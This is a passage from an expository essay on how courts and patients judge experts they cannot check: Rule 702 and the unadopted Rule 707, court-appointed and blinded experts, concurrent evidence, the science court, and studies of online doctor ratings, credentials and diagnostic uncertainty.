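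In 2002, Judge Louis Pollak of Philadelphia ruled that fingerprint examiners could not tell a jury that two prints matched, because their method failed three of the four *Daubert* factors he considered. He reconsidered the same year and let them testify. Moreno explains that Pollak's second ruling put more emphasis on the Supreme Court's statement that the factors are flexible. The 2011 test gives that ruling some support, since examiners made few false matches, but nobody had run the test when Pollak ruled.

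Koehler, who surveyed the public's beliefs about forensic science, thinks judges admit it too readily. In *Forensic Fail*, he argues that they should not admit evidence just because other judges have admitted it, or because the expert has long experience or has passed an unrealistically easy proficiency test. He thinks Rule 702 already requires proof that the expert's work is reliable, and that judges fail to enforce it.

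The judges Garrett and colleagues surveyed reported more exclusions than this criticism suggests. On average, they estimated that forensic evidence featured in 37 percent of their past cases, that they held admissibility hearings in 15 percent and that they ruled forensic evidence inadmissible in 13.5 percent. But these figures come from memory, and judges who attend training programmes may be stricter than their colleagues.

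Different exclusion rates would not prove unequal treatment. If judges excluded 40 percent of plaintiffs' toxicologists and 5 percent of DNA analysts, the reason might be that DNA analysis is more reliable. A fair comparison needs evidence of similar quality from each side. The strongest reason to suspect leniency toward forensic evidence is that courts have admitted methods such as bite-mark comparison, which judges consider among the least reliable.

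### The 2023 amendment of Rule 702

Before 2023, judges disagreed about how many of Rule 702's requirements they had to check themselves. According to Stout, a consultancy, some judges applied every requirement and excluded testimony that failed any of them, while others checked whether the method was reasonable in general and left the rest to the jury.

Suppose an economist uses a standard method to estimate a company's lost profits, but starts from sales figures that nobody can document. The first group would exclude her testimony because it lacks a sufficient factual basis. The second would let her testify and expect the other side's lawyer to attack the figures.

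The amendment took effect on 1 December 2023. It supports the first group by stating outright that the party calling the expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets each requirement.

A second change concerns experts who overstate their conclusions. The old wording required the expert to have reliably applied the method, and the new wording requires the opinion itself to reflect a reliable application. A firearms examiner might compare two cartridges carefully and then tell the jury that no other gun could have fired them. If examiners using that method declare a false match once in 66 comparisons, his opinion is more certain than the method justifies. In its note, the drafting committee advises forensic experts not to claim absolute certainty when their method is subjective and could therefore be wrong.

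Measuring the amendment's effect is as difficult as measuring *Daubert*'s. Judges may quote the new wording without changing their decisions, and lawyers may stop offering experts who would now fail. A useful test would compare the two groups of judges that Stout describes. Those who already applied every requirement had little reason to change. If the amendment works, the others should have begun to exclude more experts whose facts or conclusions are weak, while still admitting those who meet the requirements. A general rise in exclusions could also reflect the undiscriminating strictness that Kovera and McAuliff found.

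### Proposed Rule 707 and machine output

Draft Rule 707 would have applied Rule 702's requirements to machine output offered without an expert, if a human witness giving the same evidence would have had to meet them. It exempted simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers.

The advisory committee published the draft for public comment in August 2025. Some objected that the rule might encourage parties to replace experts with AI systems, because it would set out how to get the output admitted without a witness. The committee wrote in its note that this was not the intention. Others thought the existing rules already gave judges enough power to demand an expert. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the draft, which left judges to handle such evidence under the existing rules.

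Supporters of the draft could reply that parties may already try to offer machine output without an expert, and the rule would at least add a check. That check would depend on how well judges can apply it. An AI system's error rate is one of the most useful things to know about its output, but error rate is also the *Daubert* factor that judges in the 2001 survey were least able to explain.

A judge would also need the error rate for the particular task at issue. In its 1999 decision on a failed tyre, as Moreno describes it, the Supreme Court asked whether an expert could reach his particular conclusion by looking at the tyre and feeling it, not whether experts can generally learn something that way. Similarly, a program that transcribes clear recordings with 99 percent accuracy may do much worse on a muffled conversation in a noisy bar. The judge could then learn little about the disputed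 words from the developer's average. If nobody testified about the program, the opposing lawyer would have no witness to ask how often it makes mistakes on recordings like the one in the case.

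## Courts' own reforms: appointed experts, concurrent evidence and the science court

Even a judge who screens experts carefully will often admit two who contradict each other. The jury must then choose between witnesses whom the parties picked and paid. Hearing opposing experts mostly made mock jurors more sceptical in general. *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) found that competing testimony did not by itself enable unsophisticated people to decide as well as sophisticated people. Reformers have therefore tried to change how courts choose and hear experts.

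### Experts whom the judge appoints

Suppose 80 of 100 toxicologists think a product is harmless and 20 think it causes disease. If each side calls one witness, the jury hears one opinion each way and may think the field is evenly split. An expert drawn at random from the 100 would give the majority view 80 percent of the time. In a randomly drawn panel of three, most members would hold that view about 90 percent of the time.

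Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets American federal judges appoint their own experts. It does not require judges to choose them at random. The judge instructs the expert, who reports to both sides. Either side may question the expert under oath before trial and cross-examine them at trial. In most civil cases, the parties pay the expert, and the judge sets each party's share. The judge also decides whether to tell the jury who appointed the expert.

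For *Court-Appointed Experts* (1993), Cecil and Willging asked every active federal trial judge about the rule that lets them appoint experts. Of the 431 who replied, 86 had used it, about half of them only once. Yet 87 percent of those who gave an opinion thought appointed experts would help in at least some cases.

Cecil and Willging then asked 81 judges why appointments were so rare. Fifty saw an appointment as an extraordinary step, and 39 cited respect for the adversarial system, in which the parties produce the evidence. Fewer mentioned practical obstacles, such as finding a neutral expert (14), arranging payment (14) or noticing the need too late (13). A judge sitting without a jury can pause a trial for weeks while an expert works, which is hardly practical in a jury trial. Only about one in five of the appointed experts who testified did so before a jury, so the reform seldom reached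 jurors, who had the least help.

One judge paused a case in which he had to decide whether a school for disabled children would stand on an earthquake fault. He thought the distinguished experts on both sides had become advocates. He could have ruled that the plaintiffs had failed to prove the danger, but the defendants had blocked the tests that might have proved it. After the trial he appointed an expert, who recommended specific tests, and these ruled out the danger. The school went ahead, as it would have if he had ruled against the plaintiffs without the tests, but the decision now rested on new data.

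Most appointed experts gave an opinion that nobody could check so directly, and courts usually followed it. Of 58 judges who described how a disputed issue ended, 51 said the outcome was consistent with the expert's advice and two said it was not. In one group of cases, a doctor examined many workers seeking damages over their working conditions. Every jury followed the doctor's findings, which favored some workers and not others.

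This agreement does not show that judges and jurors trusted the experts too much. Judges tended to appoint an expert when the parties' evidence was missing or evenly balanced. A juror at even odds should side with any neutral expert who is right more often than wrong. If that expert is right only 60 percent of the time, the juror should still follow the expert every time, and 40 percent of the verdicts will be wrong. Cecil and Willging also cite a controlled experiment in which mock jurors gave a court-appointed expert no more weight than one called by a party.

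Accuracy therefore depends mainly on whom the judge appoints. Judges often recruited experts through personal and professional contacts, which made the search easier but did not guarantee a representative opinion. One judge objected that "to appoint an expert is to decide the case", because few experts are truly neutral. When the parties call their own experts, a biased witness at least faces one from the other side.

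### The breast implant panels

In the 1990s, thousands of women sued the makers of silicone gel breast implants, claiming the implants had caused connective tissue diseases and other illnesses throughout the body. Two federal judges turned to panels of scientists. Hooper, Cecil and Willging (2001) compared the panels in *Neutral Science Panels*, a study for the Federal Judicial Center.

| | Oregon panel | National panel |
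|---|---|---|
| Judge | Robert Jones | Sam Pointer |
| Cases | About 70 | About 27,000 |
| Task | Advise the judge on whether to admit the plaintiffs' experts | Testify on video about whether implants cause disease, for use in trials across the country |
| Time | About 4 months | 3 years |
| Cost of the panel | About $76,000 | About $940,000 |
| Lawyers to represent the scientists | None | At least $1.16 million |

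Jones asked his cousin, a retired medical professor, to help him find advisers. He appointed specialists in immunology, epidemiology, rheumatology and biochemistry. At a hearing, the two sides' experts testified one field at a time. The advisers then answered written questions about the plaintiffs' experts, such as whether their data were reliable and supported their conclusions. The advisers wrote separate reports, and the lawyers questioned them about their findings.

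Three advisers found little scientific support for the plaintiffs' experts. The epidemiologist thought that the plaintiffs' epidemiologists had generally used accepted reasoning and methods, but Jones excluded their testimony as unreliable on other grounds. He evidently had not let his advisers decide for him. Several plaintiffs' lawyers complained that he had gone against the one adviser who partly supported their side.

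Pointer wanted testimony that many courts could use, so he gave his panel more formal duties. Six people searched for panel members and spent about half their search time checking candidates for conflicts of interest. Pointer asked the four scientists they chose whether published research gave a scientific basis for the claims, and whether reasonable scientists might disagree with the panel's answer. The second question is especially useful to a non-expert, because a confident panel may still represent only one side of a divided field.

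In November 1998 the panel reported finding no good evidence that implants cause these diseases. The epidemiologist found no association between implants and connective tissue disease, and the immunologist and the rheumatologist criticised the methods of many of the studies. The scientists then testified on video for eight days, and lawyers for both sides cross-examined them.

Despite the screening, the plaintiffs' lawyers found reason to suspect one panel member, who had asked a defendant to help pay for a conference on an unrelated subject. They asked Pointer to disqualify the scientist and withdraw the report. He refused because he found the scientist's work unbiased and his own instructions about such contacts ambiguous, but he let the lawyers cross-examine at length about the matter.

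Participants' satisfaction with the panels depended largely on whether their side had gained from them. Defence lawyers thought the panels gave courts a more accurate picture, while most plaintiffs' lawyers thought the national panel had failed to resolve the science properly.

Later findings by other groups of scientists agreed with both panels, which is better evidence of accuracy. But the groups were not fully independent. They probably relied on many of the same published studies, and a 1999 Institute of Medicine volume included a review of the national panel's report.

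By early 2001 nobody had finished editing the video testimony, and most of the cases had settled. The written report had more influence, because it lowered the settlement value of claims that implants had caused disease throughout the body. Hooper and colleagues recommend such panels only for extraordinary cases, because they are expensive and suitable scientists are hard to find.

### Experts who do not know who hired them

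In *Blind Expertise* (2010), the legal scholar Christopher Robertson proposed that parties hire experts who do not know which side hired them. He wanted to remove partisan bias without relying on judges to appoint experts.

A comparison of X-ray readings in asbestos cases suggests how large the problem may be. Radiologists hired by plaintiffs' lawyers reported abnormalities 95.9 percent of the time, while a second group reported them 4.5 percent of the time. Robertson and Yokum (2012), in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, point out that defence lawyers had commissioned the second group's work. The gap shows that at least one group was badly wrong, but not how the errors were divided between them.

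Under Robertson's procedure, a lawyer sends the case file to an intermediary, who might choose an expert at random from a list of qualified people. The expert writes an opinion without knowing who requested it. If the opinion is unfavourable, the lawyer may keep it secret and hire an ordinary expert instead. Robertson's *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution* adds that a lawyer who uses a blinded opinion must disclose every other blinded opinion obtained on the same question.

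This last rule prevents a party from asking blinded experts until one agrees. Suppose each expert is right 90 percent of the time and they err independently. A single favourable opinion is nine times as likely if the party is right as if it is wrong. If the party could secretly consult up to five experts, it would find a favourable one 41 percent of the time when it was wrong, and almost always when it was right. The favourable opinion that the jury heard would then be only about 2.4 times as likely if the party was right as if it was wrong.

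Another legal scholar, Jonah Gelbach, doubts that the rule would always stop repeated consultation. If jurors knew that experts made one kind of mistake more often than the other, they might discount an unfavourable opinion, leaving the party with a reason to seek another. Robertson replies that such error rates are unknown for most expert opinions, such as a doctor's view of whether a colleague was negligent. They agree that full disclosure would keep the jury from being misled. The Civil Jury Project's *Blinded Experts*, written to persuade lawyers to try the method, describes a version that avoids the problem by allowing only one blinded expert per client.

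To test how jurors respond to blinded experts, Robertson and Yokum showed 275 mock jurors an online video of a medical malpractice trial with one medical expert on each side. In some versions, one of the two experts was blinded. Jurors found the blinded expert more credible, and blinding roughly doubled the odds of a verdict for that expert's side. When neither expert was blinded, 46 percent of jurors found the doctor negligent. A blinded expert for the patient would raise that share to about 63 percent, and one for the doctor would lower it to about 30 percent.

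The experiment measured persuasion rather than accuracy. Robertson and Yokum wrote the case so that the care was negligent, which meant that jurors who followed a blinded defence expert moved away from the intended answer. In real trials, blinded experts should more often support the side that is right. Jurors learn little from an ordinary expert, because a party could have found one whether or not it was right. But a blinded expert who is right two times in three has a likelihood ratio of 2, so jurors would be correct to double the odds that the side the expert supports is right. Nobody knows how often real blinded experts are right, and jurors would need to be told that too.

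*Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses* (2016) describes later experiments in which blinding made experts more credible during deliberation in a civil case, although jurors still gave much attention to other facts and to their own values. In a criminal case, a blinded defence expert made acquittal more likely, but a blinded prosecution expert had no similar effect. The higher standard of proof may explain the difference, since a somewhat more credible witness can create a reasonable doubt more easily than remove one.

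### Concurrent evidence

Under another reform, called concurrent evidence, the parties still choose their experts, but the experts testify together. The practice, which lawyers often call hot-tubbing, began in Australia's Competition Tribunal and spread to the Supreme Court of New South Wales. Judges there had complained of partisan experts and aggressive cross-examination. Opposing experts could also testify months apart, which made their answers hard to compare.

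Lord Justice Rupert Jackson, who led a review of the cost of English civil cases, studied the method in Australia and recommended a trial of it at home. Courts in Manchester began one in 2010, and the procedure entered the English rules in April 2013. Jackson (2016), in *Concurrent Expert Evidence*, sets out the rules, under which a typical session runs as follows:

1. Before the trial, the experts meet and write a joint statement of what they agree and disagree about.
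2. The parties turn the disagreements into an agenda.
3. At the trial, experts from the same field take the oath together.
4. For each item, the judge asks the experts in turn for their views. The judge may question each answer and invite the other expert to comment or ask questions.
5. The lawyers then ask their own questions, without repeating ground already covered.
6. The judge may summarise each expert's position and ask them to confirm or correct the summary.

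The procedure helps a judge in two ways that cross-examination often does not. An expert can challenge a technical error at once, without first explaining it to a lawyer, so the judge can more easily see which arguments go unanswered, the sign of expertise that Goldman recommends to novices. The summary in the last step also shows whether the judge has understood the dispute, although a judge who summarises both positions accurately can still prefer the wrong one.

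Testifying beside a colleague may also make experts more careful. Similarly, one defence lawyer in the breast implant cases said that the parties' experts made unusual admissions when they spoke before fellow scientists.

### What the English evaluations measured

David Waksman, the judge who oversaw the Manchester pilot, summarised it in an appendix to Jackson's lecture. Judges ordered concurrent evidence in cases about issues such as land values, building defects and disputed signatures, but most settled before trial. In those that went to trial, lawyers usually agreed that the procedure had saved time and money without making the trial less fair. Some experts narrowed their differences while testifying. Waksman does not say how many cases there were. Both sides had to consent, so the pilot probably attracted people who already expected the method to work.

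Other reports of saved time mostly compare a session with a guess about how long ordinary testimony would have taken. A family judge finished a session in four hours and thought ordinary testimony might have taken two days. A judge in a construction case spent two days on each pair of experts and thought separate testimony might have taken at least twice as long. Jackson found it hard to estimate how much money was saved. Judges also have to prepare more thoroughly, because they can't lead a technical discussion they don't understand.

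In an informal poll of construction barristers, seven of the 15 who replied were favourable to the procedure, three were hostile, four took no position, and one had forgotten that it existed. Jackson observes that most of the critics he heard from had never used it. Experience may win people over, or people who dislike the idea may avoid it.

The Civil Justice Council, which advises the government on the English civil courts, studied the method more systematically. *Concurrent Expert Evidence and 'Hot-Tubbing' in English Litigation since the 'Jackson Reforms'* (Civil Justice Council, 2016) drew on interviews and on surveys answered by 14 judges, 33 lawyers and 51 expert witnesses. The council wanted to know, among other things, why courts seemed to use the procedure so rarely. It asked participants whether they believed that concurrent evidence improved the quality of evidence and saved time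 and costs, but it did not test whether judges reached more correct decisions.

The surveys mainly sought people with experience of the method, so the respondents do not represent the whole profession. Some had used it only in arbitration or abroad. Their experience may not apply to ordinary English courts, because parties sometimes choose arbitrators for their technical knowledge.

Australian results may also overstate what England can gain. English experts usually testify one after the other, so there is no gap of several months between them for concurrent evidence to remove. They must also meet and write a joint statement whether or not they later testify together. Australian courts typically order such meetings as part of concurrent evidence but do not otherwise require them. When Australian judges find concurrent evidence clearer, the reason may therefore be the joint statement rather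 than the joint testimony.

Edmond, Ferguson and Ward (2018), in *Assessing concurrent expert evidence*, reviewed published English judgments and other evidence from the United Kingdom. They accept that concurrent evidence can work well when used skilfully, but consider the support for it largely anecdotal. Much of that support comes from specialist courts and tribunals, whose members know something of the experts' field. They doubt that it justifies wide use of the method by judges without such knowledge, who need the most help.

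### Objections to putting experts together

Jim Delany, an Australian barrister, objects that concurrent evidence makes lawyers lose control over an important part of their case. He concedes that it saves hearing time and can help a judge with complex science. The loss of control is partly intended, since lawyers can use that control to hide weaknesses as well as expose them. But a judge who leads the questioning may miss a flaw that a well-prepared opponent would have pursued. Waksman found that traditional cross-examination was still necessary when one side seriously challenged an expert's competence, independence or credibility.

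A discussion may also favour the more forceful expert. The Civil Justice Council lists experts' personalities and unequal numbers on each side among the features that matter in a session. A hesitant toxicologist with better data could be less persuasive than a fluent colleague, much as people who answered quickly but had poor evidence tended to get their way in the experiment by Pulford and colleagues.

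This risk makes the agreement that Waksman welcomed harder to interpret. The judge learns something if an expert changes her mind because she hears a good argument, but the evidence is no stronger if she just gives way to a senior or more assertive colleague. English experts write separate reports before they meet, so a judge can see who has changed position and ask why. Cross-examination also rewards confident performers, and no study has measured which procedure does so more.

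Researchers could compare the two procedures in disputes that later events settle. For instance, when experts disagree about the value of a building, its eventual sale price gives a rough answer. One group of judges could watch the experts testify together, and another could watch the same experts testify separately. Researchers could then check which group's valuations were closer to the sale price.

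### The science court

Appointed experts and concurrent evidence both leave the final decision to a judge or jury without scientific training. In 1967 the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed that scientists should judge disputed facts themselves. He was more concerned with public policy than with lawsuits. Governments often had to act on new technology before scientists agreed about its effects. He distrusted advisory committees because their members often had fixed opinions and little public accountability. Jurs (2010) explains in *Science Court* that Kantrowitz wanted to separate scientific questions from political ones, and the people who judged the science from those who argued each side.

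The sociologist Allan Mazur independently suggested something similar in 1973. His judges would be scientists, but not necessarily specialists in the disputed subject. They could decide how many cancers a certain amount of radiation would cause, but not how many a society should accept in exchange for electricity. They could also conclude that the evidence was too weak to settle the question.

A task force under President Gerald Ford adopted a version of the idea in 1976, with Kantrowitz and Mazur among its members. *The Science Court* (Mazur, 1993) describes the task force's most important addition, which was that the two sides would list the relevant facts they agreed on and those they disputed before any debate. They would then argue the disputed points before the scientific judges, whose report would go to the policymakers.

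Critics thought the plan would give a small panel too much authority, and the name "science court", coined by a journalist, added to this fear. Others argued that scientific questions could not be separated from political ones. One critic quoted by Jurs called the design "profoundly naïve, internally inconsistent, and inherently unworkable".

About 250 people discussed the plan for a science court at a meeting in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976. The anthropologist Margaret Mead, the plan's best-known critic there, came to support an experiment. By January 1977 the leaders of major scientific societies had endorsed one too. Jimmy Carter then replaced Gerald Ford as president, and the new administration had other priorities. Supporters also tried to use the procedure in a dispute over a power line in western Minnesota, but they failed, and no full test ever took place.

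Mazur and Kantrowitz ran small trials at universities. In one, Mazur acted as a go-between for scientists who disagreed about whether the electromagnetic fields around power lines were dangerous. The two sides had testified at the same hearings but had never discussed their disagreement directly. Two scientists who thought the fields were dangerous sent Mazur a list of factual claims, and their opponents replied that the claims were vague and untestable. The first side rewrote the list, and the opponents generally thought it much improved. Mazur stopped before any judges heard the case.

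Kantrowitz's trials dealt with chemical leaks at Love Canal in New York State and with the "Star Wars" missile defence plan. Mazur reports that participants could discuss the facts without arguing about policy, and that they disagreed about less than they had expected. He was a founder of the project, so he was not a neutral observer. The trials had no way to check whether the facts that both sides accepted were true.

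In every trial, the side losing the political fight wanted to take part, while the winning side had to be persuaded. Similarly, the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for the national breast implant panel when they feared that local judges would exclude their experts. The defendants opposed it, although one of them had suggested such a panel two years earlier. A side's willingness to face neutral experts may therefore depend more on its prospects without them than on whether it is right.

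After the trials, Mazur also no longer expected a panel of judges to be of much use, because the few scientific disputes left at the end needed more data to settle. He would keep only a referee to help the two sides write down what they agree and disagree about. Experts in English civil courts already produce a similar document, the joint statement, which David Grant, a judge in the Civil Justice Council's working group, called "often one of the most valuable documents in the case".

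## Patients choosing and believing doctors

Courts seldom learn whether the expert they believed was right. Patients also have to trust experts they can't check, but hospitals record which patients die, recover or have to come back. So researchers can compare what patients think of a doctor with what happens to the people that doctor treats.

A fair comparison of surgeons' death rates has to allow for how ill their patients were. In 2015 five American states published a risk-adjusted death rate for each surgeon who performed coronary bypass operations. Suppose a surgeon operates on 200 patients, whose individual risks add up to six expected deaths, and three die. The state divides three by six and multiplies the result by the statewide death rate. If that rate is 2 percent, the surgeon's adjusted rate is 1 percent. This is lower than the raw rate of 1.5 percent because the surgeon's patients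 were sicker than usual.

### Whether patients' ratings track the quality of care

Okike and colleagues (2016), in *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care*, looked up all 614 surgeons in the states' reports and found online ratings for 590, averaging 4.4 stars out of 5. The correlation between ratings and adjusted death rates was −0.06, too weak to distinguish from zero. The quarter of surgeons with the lowest death rates averaged 4.4 stars, and so did the quarter with the highest.

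Timothy Daskivich and colleagues studied 78 specialists in eight fields. The doctors' online ratings had no significant correlation with performance scores based on readmissions, length of stay and cost, according to HealthExec's *Online ratings do not correlate to physician performance*. Of the doctors with low performance scores, 5 to 32 percent also had low ratings. *Assessing extremely negative online patient reviews and complaints of musculoskeletal oncology surgeons* explains that "low" means the bottom quarter, so about 25 percent of these doctors would have had low ratings by chance if ratings were unrelated to performance.

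Healthcare Dive reports that Daskivich and colleagues took their ratings from five websites, which mostly agreed with one another. If reviewers on every site are responding to the same pleasant manner, this agreement is not evidence of clinical skill, though it may reassure a patient who checks all five.

Susan Lu and Huaxia Rui reached a different conclusion in *Can We Trust Online Physician Ratings?*, which examined patients in Florida who had bypass surgery in 2013 after arriving through the emergency department. Patients were significantly more likely to die in hospital if their surgeon had fewer than four stars than if the surgeon had a higher rating or none. The comparison does not show whether patients of highly rated surgeons did better than patients of unrated ones. A critic in Physician's Weekly pointed out that in an early version of the study only 21 percent of Florida's heart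 surgeons had any ratings, with an average of 1.9 each.

Chen (2018), in *User-Generated Physician Ratings*, matched 36,787 doctors on the review site Yelp with records from Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. In a sample of the reviews classified by readers, 81 percent described service, such as friendliness, and 44 percent described clinical matters. Doctors with more stars still did slightly better on several clinical measures.

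| Measure | Average | Difference between a one-star and a five-star doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor is board certified | 73% | +12 points |
| Eligible patient has a recommended mammogram | 67% | +2.5 points |
| Diabetic patient has a recommended eye exam | 52% | +0.8 points |
| Patient has a preventable hospital admission that year | 4% | −0.4 points |

*How Online Reviews Influence Doctor Selection*, Chen and Lee's summary of the published study, describes online reviews as "highly correlated" with clinical quality, but the 2018 figures suggest a weaker relationship. If 40 eligible women moved from one-star to five-star doctors, and the whole difference in mammogram rates were due to the doctors, about one more of them would have a mammogram.

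### Why the studies disagree

Some of these results conflict less than they seem to. With only 78 doctors, a correlation had to exceed about 0.22 to be statistically significant. Okike and colleagues studied many more, but their confidence interval still runs from about −0.14 to 0.02. A link as weak as the one Chen found could exist in both groups of doctors.

Chance also affects both ratings and death rates. The surgeons in the study by Okike and colleagues had a median of four reviews per rating. Their patients' death rate averaged about 1.7 percent. At that rate, a surgeon of average skill who performs 100 typical operations has an 18 percent chance of losing no patients, which would put him in the best quarter of surgeons, and a 24 percent chance of losing three or more, which would put him in the worst quarter.

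A weak link between patients' ratings of doctors and any one measure of quality is not entirely the patients' fault, because it also depends on the measure chosen. Patients can see whether a doctor listens, and perhaps whether she orders the usual tests, more easily than they can see whether she lowers their risk of dying. Even official measures of quality often disagree. *Association Between the Physician Quality Score in the Merit-Based Incentive Payment System* (Glance, Thirukumaran and colleagues, 2021) compared the US government's quality scores for 38,830 clinicians with results at their hospitals. The scores did not predict a hospital's overall rate of complications after surgery, although low scores among heart surgeons were associated with more deaths after bypass operations.

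Lu and Rui suggest that ratings may work better for heart surgeons because patients and their families can observe the outcome. This may help explain a result for chronic lung disease. *Are Online Reviews of Physicians Reliable Indicators of Clinical Outcomes?* (Saifee, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) compared reviews with ten years of hospital records from North Texas, and Healthcare Finance News reports that the reviews were not a reliable guide to readmission risk. People with chronic lung disease may see several doctors over many years. When their symptoms return, they can't easily tell whether a better doctor would have prevented it, much as Levy's driver can't tell whether his old brake pads needed replacing. Lu and Rui's suggestion can't explain why their result differs from that of Okike and colleagues, because both studied the same operation.

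Patients also choose their doctors, which can hide a difference in skill. In the early version of the Florida study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Can we trust online physicians' ratings?* (2014), sicker patients were more likely to choose five-star surgeons. Suppose one surgeon loses 1 percent of low-risk patients and 5 percent of high-risk ones, while a colleague loses 2 and 6 percent. The first surgeon is better with both groups. But if 80 percent of the first surgeon's patients are high-risk and only 20 percent of the colleague's are, the first surgeon's overall death rate will be 4.2 percent and the colleague's 2.8 percent. Risk adjustment corrects for this only as far as the records capture how ill each patient was. Lu and Rui focused on emergency patients, who have less opportunity to choose, and tried to model the illness that the records missed.

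When a family doctor in Norway retires, moves away or has to shorten her patient list, a computer randomly assigns her patients to other local doctors with room for them. *Does Your Doctor Matter?* (Ginja, Riise and colleagues, 2025) used this random assignment to estimate each new doctor's effect on survival, by comparing how many reassigned patients aged 55 or over died within two years. Doctors' ratings on a Norwegian review site were not significantly correlated with their effect on survival.

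This is the strongest evidence that ratings don't track survival, but the estimated differences between doctors look too large. Moving from a median doctor to one at the 75th percentile is estimated to cut the chance of dying within two years by 4.9 percentage points. A typical Norwegian of 62, the average age in the sample, has a less than 4.9% chance of dying within two years. Ginja and colleagues checked for statistical noise and found no noticeable problem. If noise remains, it could also mask a weak link with ratings.

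### What credentials and experience predict

American doctors can become board certified by passing a voluntary exam in their specialty. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* reviews three studies of whether certification predicts how heart patients fare. In the largest, which covered 101,251 Medicare patients with heart attacks, certified doctors were more likely to give recommended drugs such as aspirin, but their patients were no more likely to survive. A second study found lower mortality among certified doctors' patients. A third found no difference for patients who had bypass surgery or a catheter procedure, but fewer deaths among heart attack patients treated by certified internists.

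Certification may predict outcomes better in difficult surgery. In Japan, hospital departments with board-certified oesophageal surgeons had lower patient death rates after operations to remove part of the oesophagus, according to *Significance of the board-certified surgeon systems and clinical practice guideline adherence*. The survey compared departments, so the difference may be partly because better-equipped hospitals employ more certified surgeons.

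The evidence on medical schools is thin. Chen found that controlling for school rank did not weaken the link between Yelp ratings and clinical measures, so ratings did not just reflect the prestige of a doctor's school. Chen also reports that ratings had larger coefficients than school rank, but that comparison depends on how many places in a ranking count as equal to one star.

Patients of older doctors do not generally do better, even though older doctors have had more practice. *Association between surgeon age and postoperative complications/mortality*, a meta-analysis, found that mortality was 1.14 times as high for older surgeons' patients as for middle-aged surgeons' patients, with no clear difference in major complications. If 2 percent of the middle-aged surgeons' patients die, that is about three more deaths per 1,000 patients. A study described in *Can a doctor be too old to practice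 medicine?* found that hospital patients of older doctors were more likely to die than those of younger doctors at the same hospital, except when the doctor treated many patients. Recent practice may therefore matter more than years since graduation.

Ginja and colleagues found a similar but small disadvantage for older family doctors. All the traits and working habits the researchers recorded, including age, sex and specialist status, together explained less than 1 percent of the variation in doctors' effect on survival. A patient who knew all of these things would still know very little about which doctor was better. These doctors had all met a high standard by qualifying to practise, so the result does not show that training is worthless.

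Doctors' opinions of one another are another possible cue. *The Validity of Online Patient Ratings of Physicians* (McGrath, Priestley and colleagues, 2018) found no overall difference in patient ratings between doctors whom their peers had named among "America's Top Doctors" and other doctors, although ratings did differ in four specialties, including family medicine. A larger study, *Coverage, Traits, and Geographic Distribution of Online Surgeon Reviews*, found that surgeons with this kind of recognition had higher ratings. Neither study compared the peers' choices with patients' survival, so they can't show whether doctors judge other doctors better than patients do.

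### How patients respond to a doctor's doubts

Patients who can't assess a diagnosis may go by how sure the doctor sounds, as the confidence heuristic predicts. A 2017 review found only four suitable studies of how patients react when a doctor admits uncertainty, and their results conflicted. In one, 66 family doctors and 550 of their patients agreed that admitting uncertainty damaged patients' confidence, especially when the doctor did so aloud. In another, which used recordings of 216 clinic visits, patients were more satisfied when the doctor expressed uncertainty along with certain other remarks, but this may be because doctors who talk this way are better communicators.

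An experiment can separate the effect of admitting doubt from the effect of the doctor's manner. *Patient perspectives on how physicians communicate diagnostic uncertainty* (2018) compared three ways of expressing doubt about a diagnosis. Stating the doubt explicitly made the doctor seem less competent and reduced trust, according to a summary in Cox, Hatfield and colleagues (2025), *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*. Doctors can also express doubt less directly, for example by naming the most likely cause and mentioning others.

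Cox and colleagues' own experiment had a more favourable result. They showed 111 members of the British public two videos of a consultation about either a headache or a change in bowel habit. The doctor expressed a good deal of uncertainty in one video and none in the other, but the videos were otherwise the same. About 64 percent preferred the uncertain version, even though it worried participants 1.1 points more on a scale from 0 to 10. They did not trust the uncertain doctor less or think him less competent, and if anything their average ratings for both were slightly higher.

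The two experiments may have had different results because they tested different things. The 2018 experiment compared ways of expressing uncertainty, while Cox and colleagues compared expressing it with leaving it out. Their participants also saw both versions, so they could notice what the more confident doctor had failed to mention, whereas a real patient usually hears only one. Most participants were over 50 and had degrees, and none was waiting for a diagnosis.

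Even patients who welcome honesty can't learn much from a doctor's tone if doctors differ in how readily they admit doubt. Cox, Hatfield and Fritz (2024), in *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, gave 36 hospital doctors the same four written cases and asked them to explain each as they would to a patient. The doctors varied markedly in how much uncertainty they mentioned. *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care* describes an earlier study in which actors posing as patients told doctors they feared something serious, and "I don't know" was the least common reply.

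Suppose a doctor mentions doubt in 40 percent of unclear cases and 10 percent of clear ones. If she mentions it, the odds that the case is unclear should quadruple. If she doesn't, they should fall by only a third, because she also stays silent in most unclear cases.

### The cues that patients act on

In a survey of 1,000 surgical patients at the Mayo Clinic, cited in *Correlation of Online Physician Rating Subscores and Association With Overall Satisfaction*, 75 percent said they would choose a doctor, and 88 percent said they would avoid one, based on ratings alone.

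Patients' behaviour suggests a smaller effect. Li, Chou and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing the Impact of Online Ratings and Report Cards on Patient Choice*, studied 10,742 people who had bypass surgery in Pennsylvania from 2008 to 2017. Patients favoured surgeons with at least four stars, but were willing to travel only about 1.1 miles farther for the higher rating, according to the study's model. An official report card showing fewer deaths than expected had no detectable effect. Surgeons with such a report card performed only 6 percent of the operations, so the study may have missed a small effect. Patients may not know that the report cards exist, or may find them hard to understand.

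Patients tended to avoid surgeons who were missing from the report cards, which left out anyone with fewer than 30 bypass operations in the period. This makes sense if surgeons who operate often are safer. Norwegian patients who changed doctors voluntarily chose less well, moving towards doctors who were popular, experienced, specialised and highly rated, but not towards those whose patients lived longer. Popularity was a slightly useful cue, because doctors with longer patient lists had somewhat better results.

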